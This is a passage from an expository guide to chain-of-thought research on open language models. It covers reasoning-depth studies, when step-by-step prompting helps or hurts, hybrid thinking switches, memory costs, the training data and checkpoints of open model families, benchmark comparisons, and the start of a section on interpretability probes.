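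Other experiments have measured how many steps a model can manage without writing anything. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked for the sum of the numbers for certain words. The task required no planning or factual knowledge. When answering directly, Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 all scored below 80% accuracy on sums of two numbers. The reasoning models managed far longer sums, about 200 numbers for DeepSeek-R1 and over 1,000 for GPT-5.

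*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests models on a map with several equally long branches leading out from a center. The model is given the end of one branch and must name the first point on that branch, so it has to work back through every point in between. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off, managed seven steps after seeing a few examples. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o managed five after fine-tuning on the task. Models trained to write the steps down solved maps with twenty steps, the longest in the experiment.

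The two limits differ partly because the studies set different thresholds. Sinha and colleagues required 80% accuracy, while Xu and colleagues only required a model to do detectably better than guessing. Training also shifts the limit. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) shows that models learn to do more steps without writing them out if training starts with short problems and moves on to longer ones. On a test of deduction, Qwen3-1.7B trained this way scored 14.3 points higher than the same model trained without the gradual build-up. The number of steps a model can do without writing is not fixed, so an experimenter has to plot direct accuracy against the number of steps for the model in question, and use problems long enough that it fails when answering directly.

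### When a chain of thought lowers accuracy

In Kurtulush's table, a chain of thought lowered Qwen2.5 7B's HumanEval score by 28.7 points. *Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) examines such losses more closely in small models built for programming. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models, with and without a short comment telling the model to think step by step.

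| Model on HumanEval | Direct (%) | Chain of thought (%) | CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, base | 9.8 | 23.2 | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 83.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 86.6 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, base | 9.1 | 6.7 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, instruction-tuned | 67.7 | 65.9 | −1.8 |

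Only the two results for the 1.5B model are statistically significant. The test has 164 problems, too few to measure small differences reliably. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a single score on a test of that size at about 4 points for a model that solves half the problems.

The program's 512-token limit on answers explains only a small part of the loss. A model that explains first may run out of room for the code, and the 1.5B instruction-tuned model did hit the limit more often with a chain of thought, in 9.1% of answers against 1.2%. All of the answers that hit the limit failed, but accuracy also fell by 14.4 points on the answers that weren't cut off. The base model's gain may not come entirely from reasoning, because the comment also made its answers shorter, and the share that hit the limit fell from 48% to 38%.

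Ghoshal and colleagues suspect that the two families differ because Qwen's instruction data had more explanatory prose around the code, but they can't check this because neither developer has released its training data. The two studies also disagree about Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. One tested a general model and the other a coding model, with different prompts and token limits. In Kurtulush's experiment, the 7B model beat the 32B model at direct answers, 74.4% to 62.2%, which suggests that something besides reasoning ability affected those scores. Kurtulush calls the 7B model's loss genuine but unexplained.

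Thinking can also make larger models less accurate. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on tasks about the letters in words, such as spotting palindromes. With four examples in the prompt, the model scored 95.2% without thinking and 88.6% with it. Thinking made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compared 53 models on simple mathematics and found that models trained for long chains of thought typically wrote about 18 times as many tokens and were less accurate. The tasks in both papers were easy enough that the models had little to gain from thinking, and a long trace gave them more chances to make mistakes.

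### Is there a minimum size?

Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, found that chain of thought starts to help at about 1.6 billion parameters, far below the roughly 100 billion that Wei and colleagues concluded in 2022 were needed. They tested 23 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, with seven worked examples in the prompt. GPT-2 XL, with 1.54 billion parameters, scored 19.6%, and Stable LM 2, with 1.64 billion, scored 43.0%. They also tested six kinds of logical proof, with 100 questions each. On proof by contradiction, GPT-2 XL got none right and the instruction-tuned Stable LM 2 got 22%.

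This is weak evidence for a threshold. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and Stable LM 2 in 2024, so the two models differ in many ways besides the 100 million parameters between them. The OpenELM models didn't fit the pattern on CommonsenseQA. On proof by cases, Hsiao and Dutta suggest a threshold of around 1.1 billion parameters, but an OpenELM model with 270 million got 41%. Some of the failures came from the format of the responses. The smallest GPT-2 scored 4.2% on questions with five options, where guessing would give 20%, and software couldn't find an answer in more than 200 of its responses. The main results also have no direct-answer baseline, so they show which models did well with a chain of thought but not which ones gained from it.

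The study's own fine-tuning experiment suggests that training matters more than size. After training on example proofs, the 270-million-parameter OpenELM model went from 3% to 46% on proof by contradiction, about twice the score of the Stable LM model that was supposedly above the threshold. Some other small models got worse, though.

The size threshold no longer holds for newer models. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 950 million parameters that scored 15.5 on AIME, compared with 0.6 for the older OLMo 2 model with 1.48 billion parameters and 0.3 for SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the size needed for chain of thought keeps falling as developers fine-tune models for it. An experimenter in 2026 has no reason to rule out a model with a billion parameters because of its size, but should still measure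 its CoT gain on the task.

### Finding the answer in the output

Software usually scores these experiments by searching the output for a set phrase or a boxed number. If a model doesn't keep to the format, the software may count a correct answer as wrong, and these errors can easily be more common in one condition than in the other. An earlier draft of Kurtulush's study reported a larger gain for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval than on either mathematics test. After the software was corrected, the HumanEval gain was 23.2 points, less than half the gain on mathematics. In the final version, the software found no usable answer in 0.9% of chain-of-thought responses and 0.5% of direct ones, excluding HumanEval. These rates are too low to matter next to gains of more than 50 points.

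A model can also stop writing out its reasoning. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 models stopped writing steps once the conversation contained several turns with only final answers, even though the prompt still included the instruction to write them. If they hadn't checked the outputs, they would have mistaken direct answers for chain-of-thought answers. They used Qwen3's thinking mode instead, which kept producing reasoning traces.

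### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A base model is suitable for studying where reasoning comes from, because instruction tuning and reinforcement learning have not yet shaped its answers. But it tends to need worked examples in the prompt, and its training data may already include reasoning traces, as Olmo 3's does.

An instruction-tuned model is the easiest to test both with and without chain of thought, since it will usually answer directly or show its reasoning on request. Its traces are short and take few resources to record. However, developers have often trained such models to explain their answers, so the instruction "answer directly" may not prevent reasoning in the output unless the length is also capped.

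A reasoning model can solve much harder problems, and its traces contain behavior that short traces mostly lack, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach. However, it is difficult to compare its answers with and without thinking, because a model trained to think before every answer has no natural way to skip it. A separate model can provide the comparison, such as DeepSeek-V3 for DeepSeek-R1. But reinforcement learning and fine-tuning changed R1's weights, so a difference between the two models could come from any part of that training.

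Hybrid models such as Qwen3 avoid this problem because the same weights can answer with or without thinking. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) explains that the software turns thinking off by adding an empty thinking section to the prompt, so the model continues as if it had already finished thinking. Everything else stays the same. On 90 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B scored 74% with thinking on and 17% with it off.

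The switch also lets researchers isolate the prompt's effect on the model's activations. Zhu and colleagues fed Qwen3 the same response twice, once after each kind of prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The weights and the response were identical, so the difference could only come from the prompt. Comparing two separate models would also have picked up everything that training had changed.

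Turning thinking off doesn't stop the model from reasoning in its answer. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still wrote about 2,700 tokens per AIME problem. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had another language model judge such answers from three sizes of Qwen3, and it found reasoning in 92–100% of them. They also trained three models from the same Qwen2.5 base: one on examples with thinking, one on examples without, and a hybrid on both. The models' accuracies on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, were as follows.

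| Comparison | Thinking (%) | No thinking (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hybrid model, switch on and off | 86.1 | 77.4 | 8.7 |
| Two separately trained models | 86.7 | 53.1 | 33.6 |

The hybrid wrote 2,971 tokens on average with thinking off, while the model trained only on examples without thinking wrote 430. An experimenter who assumed the switch turned off all reasoning would greatly underestimate the gain from CoT. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) uses Qwen3's switch to compare conditions with and without CoT, so the same concern applies there. Comparing the two separate models doesn't give a clean figure either, because their training data differed. It is probably best to use one hybrid model for both conditions and, for the one without CoT, to turn thinking off, instruct the model to give only the answer and cap the output at a few dozen tokens. That keeps the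 weights the same and leaves no room for written working.

### Memory and storage

Most released models store each weight in two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB and one with 32 billion takes up 64 GB. DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion, would need 670 GB even at one byte per weight. Compressing a model's weights saves memory but changes them slightly, so the activations no longer exactly match those of the original model.

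Generating a trace takes memory beyond the model's weights, because the program stores some results for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. In Llama 3.1 8B, these results are two sets of 8 × 128 numbers in each of 32 layers, or about 131 kB per token. A 10,000-token trace therefore adds 1.3 GB to the 16 GB of weights, and 16 such traces generated at once add 21 GB.

Recording activations takes up storage as well. Language models do their calculation in a series of layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers, or vector, for every token. In a model with 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, saving all of these vectors for one 10,000-token trace takes

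36 × 4,096 × 2 bytes × 10,000 ≈ 2.9 GB

For the 500 problems in the earlier example, that would be about 1.5 TB. Saving only one layer takes 82 MB per trace, or 41 GB for the whole set. Attention weights, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, take far more space because there is one for every pair of tokens. Llama 3.1 8B calculates a separate set in each of its 1,024 attention heads (32 per layer), so the weights for a single 10,000-token trace take about 100 GB.

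Training a model needs more memory than running it. The usual method stores at least three additional numbers for each weight, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs at least 56 GB, not counting activations. Hsiao and Dutta fine-tuned only models with up to 355 million parameters so that training would fit on one 40 GB GPU. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by freezing the original weights and training a much smaller set of added ones, which avoids most of the extra memory.

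Simply measuring a CoT gain is cheap by comparison. Kurtulush rented GPUs for the whole study for less than $5.

### The least access each experiment needs

Some experiments don't need a downloadable model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface, which was enough because they only had to score its answers. Zhu and colleagues needed the weights because they replaced some of Qwen3's activations while it was writing. Ghoshal and colleagues had the weights of both coding models but couldn't test their explanation without the training data. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models and check them on the task at hand. This is sensible for chain-of-thought experiments too, because follow-up questions often need more access than the first experiment did. The table gives the minimum access needed for each kind of experiment.

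| Experiment | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| Measure the CoT gain | An interface that allows answers both with and without reasoning |
| Test how the wording of a prompt affects accuracy | An interface |
| Count or classify the steps in a trace | An interface that returns the full trace |
| Edit or shorten a trace and see whether the answer changes | An interface that lets the model continue from supplied text, or the weights |
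| Follow the probability of an answer as the trace grows | Next-token probabilities for supplied text |
| Change the rule for choosing each token | Next-token probabilities at every step, which in practice usually means the weights |
| Fine-tune a model and score its answers | The provider's fine-tuning service, or the weights |
| Record or change activations | The weights |
| Find out when in training an ability appears | Intermediate checkpoints |
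| Check whether test questions were in the training data | The full training data |
| Remove some training examples and train again | The training data and code, and a checkpoint from before that stage |

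## Which open models qualify

As of December 2026, experimenters who need only weights can choose from many good reasoning models, and Qwen is the obvious first choice. Far fewer developers also release training data and checkpoints. Among their models, Olmo 3 has the most complete record of how it learned to reason, while K2-Horizon comes in more sizes and probably reasons better. K2-V2 and Apertus 1.5 suit narrower purposes.

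### The main open-weight families

Chain-of-thought studies on downloadable models mostly use five families: Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and Google's Gemma. Experimenters can read the full trace from any of these models because they run the model on their own machine. The families differ in whether the model writes a long trace and whether the developer also released the base model.

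Several of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. A model called 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. This saves computing time but not memory, since the machine still has to hold all the weights.

| Family | Sizes | Licence | Base model available? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 235B | Apache 2.0 | Yes for 8B, no for 32B | Long trace, with an off switch |
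| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Meta's own | Yes | Short steps on request |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | MIT | Yes | Long trace |
| R1 distilled versions | 1.5B to 70B | MIT, plus Meta's terms for those built on Llama | Yes, from Alibaba or Meta | Long trace |
| gpt-oss | 20B, 120B | Apache 2.0 | No | Long trace, three levels of effort |
| Gemma 3 | 1B to 27B | Google's own | Yes | Short steps on request |

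Some Qwen3 models fit on one graphics card, and their thinking mode can be turned on or off, so an experimenter can compare answers with and without reasoning on the same weights. But only some sizes have a released base model. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo with the base version of Qwen3 8B, and note that Qwen3 32B has no released base model. To see what reasoning training changed in a Qwen model of that size, an experimenter has to use the older Qwen2.5.

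Alibaba has since released stronger models. Qwen3.8-27B has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The usage instructions in AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.8 27B* show that thinking is on by default, as is "preserve thinking", which keeps traces from earlier turns of a conversation available to the model. An experimenter should fix and report both settings, because a model that can read its old traces may answer a follow-up question differently. The much larger Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, so few laboratories could run it. Its downloadable version handles only text and has a custom licence with extra conditions for large businesses, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

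The first open-weight Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). A compressed version runs on a card with 24 GB of memory, according to 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026). Qwen's Hugging Face page also has a version with one byte per weight, which should take about 35 GB. The flagship model, Qwen4-Max, is closed, according to Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026). For now, Qwen3 has the advantage that other researchers have already published results on it, though Qwen4-35B-A3B may turn out to be an excellent choice.

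Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and doesn't write long traces, but it is still useful for studying short ones. In Kurtulush's experiment, a chain of thought raised the 8B model's GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points. Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model under Apache 2.0. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) notes that Meta distilled it from Muse. According to Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, the likely teacher, Muse Spark, is available only through Meta's interface. Muse Glimmer is a dense model, so it uses all its weights for every token. That makes it simpler to analyse than a mixture of experts, where an experimenter also has to track which weights were active.

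DeepSeek-R1 is too large for most laboratories, so researchers tend to use the distilled versions. Newer models of similar size outscore them. Ettinger and colleagues measured 54.9% on the 2024 AIME for the distilled 7B model and 74.0% for Qwen3 8B. The distilled models are still convenient for before-and-after comparisons because they were made without reinforcement learning, so any difference between a distilled model and its starting point comes from training on R1's text. Experimenters need to check which model each one started from, since the two smallest began as Qwen2.5-Math, not the general Qwen2.5.

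OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the same month Hugging Face published *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). The larger version has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, which is useful for studying trace length without changing any weights. But OpenAI has not released a base model, so nobody outside the company can measure what the reasoning training changed. OpenAI's listed releases from late September to early November 2026 include several new closed models but no successor to gpt-oss.

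Google's current family of open models is Gemma 4, which includes models with 12 and 31 billion parameters. They can generate a chain of thought before answering. Google switched from its own licence to Apache 2.0 for this version. Gemma 3 is still the better-documented choice for experiments on short chains of thought.

### What the fully open families contain

All the models above have secret training data. The next table covers the four main families whose developers released their training data, as well as Marin, a project based at Stanford.

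| Family | Sizes | Versions | Checkpoints | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7B, 32B | Base, Think, Instruct; RL-Zero at 7B only | From every stage | Every stage, including reasoning traces |
| K2-V2 | 70B | Base, Instruct with three levels of effort | From the whole training run | Pretraining, mid-training and fine-tuning |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B, 70B | Base, final model with a thinking switch | Major ones, plus one after each later stage | Every stage |
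| K2-Horizon | 0.9B, 3.7B, 7B, 32B, 36B-A4B, 375B-A23B | Final reasoning models | 380 in total | 21.6 TB for pretraining; pipelines for later stages |
| Marin | 8B, 32B | Base; Instruct at 8B | From successive phases | Yes |

### Olmo 3 and 3.1

Ai2 trained Think, Instruct and RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 from its base models. For RL-Zero, which exists only at 7B, Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It made separate RL-Zero versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general tasks, and one for a mixture of these.

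Olmo 3.1 later added Think and Instruct models at 32B and new RL-Zero versions for mathematics and code. To make the Think model, Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 72.5% to 78.1%. They stopped for lack of computing power, before the gains had levelled off.

These branches let an experimenter compare different ways of training a model to reason from the same starting point. Ai2 trained each Think model first on examples of long traces, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, and released the weights after each step. It trained RL-Zero without the examples. Ai2 also checked RL-Zero's training questions against the pretraining and mid-training data and removed the overlap, so the model is less likely to get rewards by recalling answers. Researchers outside Alibaba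 can't do this check for a Qwen base model.

Few researchers could repeat the whole process, which took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs for the 32B Think model. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Ai2 therefore published smaller samples of the data for cheaper experiments, with 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for mid-training.

The main drawback of the Think models is that Ai2 generated most of their example traces with QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, and DeepSeek-R1. A habit such as rechecking each result may therefore have come from one of these two models. RL-Zero avoids the fine-tuning stage, but its base model was also trained on some reasoning traces during mid-training. In some Olmo 3 layers, each token can attend only to a limited stretch of recent text, so an experimenter who wants to trace attention from the final answer back to an early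 step has to look at the other layers.

### K2-V2 and K2-Horizon

Both K2 families come from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes a dense model with 70 billion parameters. The team pretrained it on about 12 trillion tokens of mostly natural text, then introduced reasoning during mid-training while extending the context length to 512,000 tokens. Finally, they did a simple round of fine-tuning at three levels of reasoning effort, without reinforcement learning.

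That makes K2-V2 a good starting point for applying reinforcement learning to a strong model whose history is known. The team argues that researchers learn little from training weak base models to reason, and released K2-V2 partly to give them a stronger one. As the team sampled more answers to each problem, the chance that at least one was correct kept rising, which suggests that reinforcement learning would have correct attempts to reward.

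The obvious problem with K2-V2 is its size. The weights take 140 GB, and each token of a trace adds about 330 kB, so a 32,000-token trace needs about 10 GB more. Its output may also be hard to score. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, *K2-V2* reports 90.0 for the model at high effort, while Ettinger and colleagues list 85.3 in one table and 68.7 in another. Differences that large suggest settings or answer formats matter a lot, so anyone using K2-V2 should read a sample of outputs before trusting an automatic score.

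*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) extends this approach to six models. The 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models were trained on the same corpus of 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, so experimenters can study how a chain-of-thought ability depends on size without also changing the data. The 32B and 36B-A4B models allow a similar comparison between a dense model and a mixture of experts. The other two models are harder to compare with these four, because the 0.9B model was trained on about 5 trillion tokens and the 375B model on about 15 trillion.

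The comparison is also much cleaner for the base checkpoints than for the finished models. The 3.7B and 7B models had reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning, then a short stage to stop them from getting stuck in repetitive loops. The 32B and 36B-A4B models had only the fine-tuning. If the finished 7B and 32B models reason differently, the cause could therefore be their training as well as their size.

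The K2-Horizon team copied the number of layers, the width and the attention heads of its three larger dense models from Qwen3 4B, 8B and 32B. This could be very useful for interpretability, because an experimenter who finds a mechanism in Qwen3 8B could look for it in K2-Horizon 7B, which has nearly the same shape but different and mostly public training data. The match isn't exact, since the team changed how each layer rescales its numbers.

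The K2-Horizon models need more memory than their names suggest. The sizes in the names exclude the parameters that convert tokens into vectors and back, which are numerous because the models have a large vocabulary. The 7B model has 9.0 billion parameters in total and takes 18 GB, and the 3.7B model takes 10 GB.

K2-Horizon is less suitable than K2-V2 for studying how reasoning first appears. Its pretraining data included about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, some of it written to teach mathematical reasoning and planning, so even an early checkpoint had probably been trained on many worked solutions. Most of K2-V2's deliberate training in reasoning came later. Researchers also have to regenerate the data for K2-Horizon's later training stages. Its developers made most of the fine-tuning data with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models.

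### Apertus 1.5

The Swiss Apertus models have the most cautiously chosen training data. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that they trained only on openly available data and removed pages whose owners had opted out of crawling, even from older collections. Every dataset can be downloaded. The first generation was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, so the family is also a good choice for comparing chains of thought across languages.

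Version 1.5 added a switch for turning thinking on or off, and thinking helps most in mathematics. On MATH-500, it raised the 8B model's accuracy from 51.2% to 71.4% and the 70B model's from 64.0% to 73.6%. The gains on GSM8K were smaller, at 7.2 points for the 8B model and 1.4 for the 70B. The 8B model is the better subject for this comparison because thinking changes its accuracy more, and it also takes less compute to run.

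The true gain from CoT is probably larger than the difference between scores with thinking on and off. With thinking off, the 8B Apertus model still solved 78.5% of GSM8K problems, whereas the 7B and 8B models in Kurtulush's experiment solved 14–23% when they had no room to write steps. Apertus was very likely still writing short solutions in its answers, as Qwen3 does.

Apertus is also much weaker at reasoning than Olmo. In the same evaluation, the 8B Apertus model scored 22.9% on the 2024 AIME with thinking on, while Olmo 3 7B Think scored 74.2%. The 70B Apertus model scored 27.9%. Apertus is suitable for school-level word problems and moderately hard mathematics, but it would produce few correct traces on competition problems.

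### Smaller and older models

In the Apertus evaluation, the 8B Instruct model from Marin, a smaller project, scored 81.2% on GSM8K without thinking, close to Olmo 3 7B Instruct's 83.5%, but only 38.0% on MATH-500, compared with Olmo's 77.2%. Marin is most useful for work on base models because its released phases show how changes in the data mix affected the same model.

SmolLM3, from Hugging Face, has 3 billion parameters and can answer with or without thinking. Hugging Face trained it on examples and preferences but not with reinforcement learning, as Ettinger and colleagues note, so its long traces come from imitation. AMD's Instella is the same size and includes Instella-Math, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Comparing the two would not isolate what reinforcement learning adds, because they also differ in all their earlier training. Olmicro, a suite of small, fully open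 models, followed in November 2026.

Pythia and BLOOM are older and much less useful for chain-of-thought experiments. EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023 as a set of models with up to 12 billion parameters and 154 checkpoints each, and it is still good for studying how language models memorise text or learn grammar. But each model was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, roughly a twentieth as many as the 7B Olmo 3 base model, and none went through mid-training on worked solutions, so their checkpoints show little multi-step reasoning.

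BLOOM has a similar weakness and is also very large. Its 176 billion parameters take up about 350 GB. It dates from 2022, when the large downloadable models that researchers tested gained almost nothing from chain of thought. Pythia or BLOOM could still serve as a control, because if a supposed sign of reasoning is just as strong in Pythia, it is probably a sign of something else.

### Reasoning scores

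The table compares each fully open family with suitable published scores to open-weight models of similar size. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Scores are percentages, and only the two scores in the same row are comparable.

| Fully open model | Score | Open-weight model | Score | Test | Measured by | Date and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 64.6 | Qwen3 8B | 67.8 | AIME 2025 | Ettinger and colleagues | 2025; 32K tokens, temperature 0.6 |
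| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 78.1 | Qwen3 32B | 70.9 | AIME 2025 | Ettinger and colleagues | 2025; 32K tokens, temperature 0.6 |
| K2-V2 70B | 85.8 | Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0 | MATH-500 | Xu and colleagues | 2026; thinking off |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 64.0 | Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0 | MATH-500 | Xu and colleagues | 2026; thinking off |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 51.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.6 | MATH-500 | Xu and colleagues | 2026; thinking off |
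| Marin 8B | 38.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.6 | MATH-500 | Xu and colleagues | 2026; thinking off |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 48.5 | MiniCPM5 1B | 40.4 | AIME 2026 | *K2-Horizon* | 2026; temperature 0.6 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 90.8 | Qwen3.5 4B | 85.7 | AIME 2026 | *K2-Horizon* | 2026; 500K tokens, temperature 1.0 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 90.2 | Qwen3.5 9B | 88.0 | AIME 2026 | *K2-Horizon* | 2026; 500K tokens, temperature 1.0 |
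| K2-Horizon 32B | 82.8 | Qwen3.8 27B | 90.5 | GPQA Diamond | *K2-Horizon* | 2026; temperature 1.0 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 80.8 | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 84.1 | GPQA Diamond | *K2-Horizon* | 2026; temperature 1.0 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 87.3 | MiniMax M3 428B-A23B | 92.9 | GPQA Diamond | *K2-Horizon* | 2026; temperature 1.0 |

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and higher values give more varied text. The settings for K2-Horizon are the same as those for the K2 models.

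Fully open models now do about as well as open-weight models of similar size in competition mathematics, at least up to 32 billion parameters. They do worse on questions that also require scientific knowledge. K2-Horizon 7B beats Qwen3.5 9B on the 2026 AIME but scores lower on GPQA Diamond, with 75.6% to Qwen's 80.6%. Olmo is also weaker at logic puzzles. On ZebraLogic, which involves working out who lives in which house from a list of clues, Olmo 3 7B Think scored 66.5% and Qwen3 8B scored 85.2%.

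Small differences in the table mean little because an AIME year has only 30 problems. Ettinger and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each problem, and repeated runs differed by only about half a point, but that doesn't show whether a different 30 problems would have given a similar score. For a score of 78.1%, the standard error from the choice of problems could be as large as 7.5 points, which is more than Olmo's lead over Qwen3 32B.

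The 2026 AIME is also becoming too easy for these models, since K2-Horizon 3.7B scores slightly higher than the 7B. On the February 2026 round of HMMT, a harder student competition, the 7B leads 77.8% to 75.2%. GPQA Diamond is too hard for the smallest model, K2-Horizon 0.9B, which scored 27.3%, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. Its traces on that test probably aren't worth studying.

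Scores for the same model can differ widely between evaluations. Olmo 3 7B Think scored 95.1% on MATH in Ettinger and colleagues' tests and 74.0% in Xu and colleagues' tests, but its 2024 AIME scores were close (71.6% and 74.2%). The MATH gap may come mostly from the scoring software, because MATH answers include fractions and formulas, which are harder for software to find and check than AIME's whole numbers.

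Token limits matter too. Ettinger and colleagues stopped every model at about 32,000 tokens and warn that this may hurt K2-V2, whose developers allow four times as many. Even so, K2-V2 scored 70.3% on the 2025 AIME, level with Qwen3 32B. The K2 Team let its 3.7B and 7B models write up to 500,000 tokens per problem. For K2-Horizon 7B, a trace of that length would take up about 74 GB of memory on top of the weights, so someone with one ordinary graphics card can't count on reproducing the published score.

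### Choosing a model

A 24 GB graphics card can hold a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters without compression, but the traces have to be fairly short. K2-Horizon 7B leaves 6 GB free, enough for one trace of up to about 40,000 tokens. An 80 GB card does the same for models of about 32 billion parameters. The hardware in the table is for running the models and recording some activations, not for training.

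| Purpose | Model | Hardware | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit traces or record activations | Qwen3 8B | One 24 GB card | Secret training data |
| Compare thinking on and off | Qwen3 8B | One 24 GB card | It still reasons in its answers with thinking off |
| Make that comparison with known training data | Apertus 1.5 8B | One 24 GB card | Weak at competition mathematics |
| Study short chains of thought | Llama 3.1 8B | One 24 GB card | An old model with secret data |
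| Look for the source of a reasoning habit in the data | Olmo 3 7B Think | One 24 GB card, plus storage for the data | Other models wrote its example traces |
| Study reinforcement learning without example traces | Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | One 24 GB card | Only one size |
| Study the effect of size | K2-Horizon 3.7B, 7B and 32B base checkpoints | One 80 GB card | All of them read synthetic reasoning text in pretraining |
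| Work on a laptop | K2-Horizon 0.9B | About 4 GB | Little scientific knowledge |
| Study the strongest reasoning on one card | Qwen3.8-27B | One 80 GB card | Secret training data |
| Apply new reinforcement learning to a large base model | K2-V2 70B | A cluster | Cost |

For most new projects, Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B make a sensible pair. Results from Qwen3 8B are easy to compare with earlier work, and the experimenter can switch to Olmo for questions about training data.

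Testing two models is also better than testing one, because a result might be peculiar to a single family. But Olmo 3 Think was fine-tuned on traces from a Qwen model and DeepSeek-R1, so a habit that appears in both Olmo and Qwen may have a single origin. K2-V2 would be a more independent check for those who can run it, since much of its instruction data came from gpt-oss. Those with a smaller budget can use Olmo's RL-Zero version, which was not fine-tuned on those traces.

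## Interpretability experiments on open weights

An experimenter who has a model's weights can pause the calculation at any layer, save the activations, change them and let the calculation continue. Interpretability researchers use this access to work out how a model gets from a question to an answer. When they study chains of thought, they mostly want to know whether the model uses the written steps to reach its answer.

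In a multiple-choice version of the earlier apples problem, the options are 9, 10, 27 and 29. The model writes that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and chooses 9. A probe can help show when the model arrived at 9, and replacing activations tests whether its answer depends on the written 3.

### Reading activations and training probes

Each layer adds to every token's vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The rest comes from a block that processes each token separately.

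The numbers in a saved vector have no labels. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some known fact from them. The simplest kind is linear:

P(yes | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the saved vector and σ turns any number into a probability. Training sets *w* and *b* but doesn't change the language model's weights.

For the apples trace, the experimenter would first train a probe on traces from many other multiple-choice questions to predict the model's final choice from its activations partway through a trace. If the probe then gives option 9 a probability of 30% at the end of the apples question and 95% after "23 − 20 = 3", the final answer became predictable while the model was writing the first step. If the probability was already 95% at the end of the question, the steps may have made little difference.

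Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and the 120B version of gpt-oss in *Reasoning Theater*. Linear probes on single tokens performed close to chance, so they trained attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token in the trace. They compared the attention probes with two other methods. One was to cut the trace short and force the model to answer. The other was to have Gemini 2.5 Flash read the partial trace and name the answer, if any, that the model had settled on.

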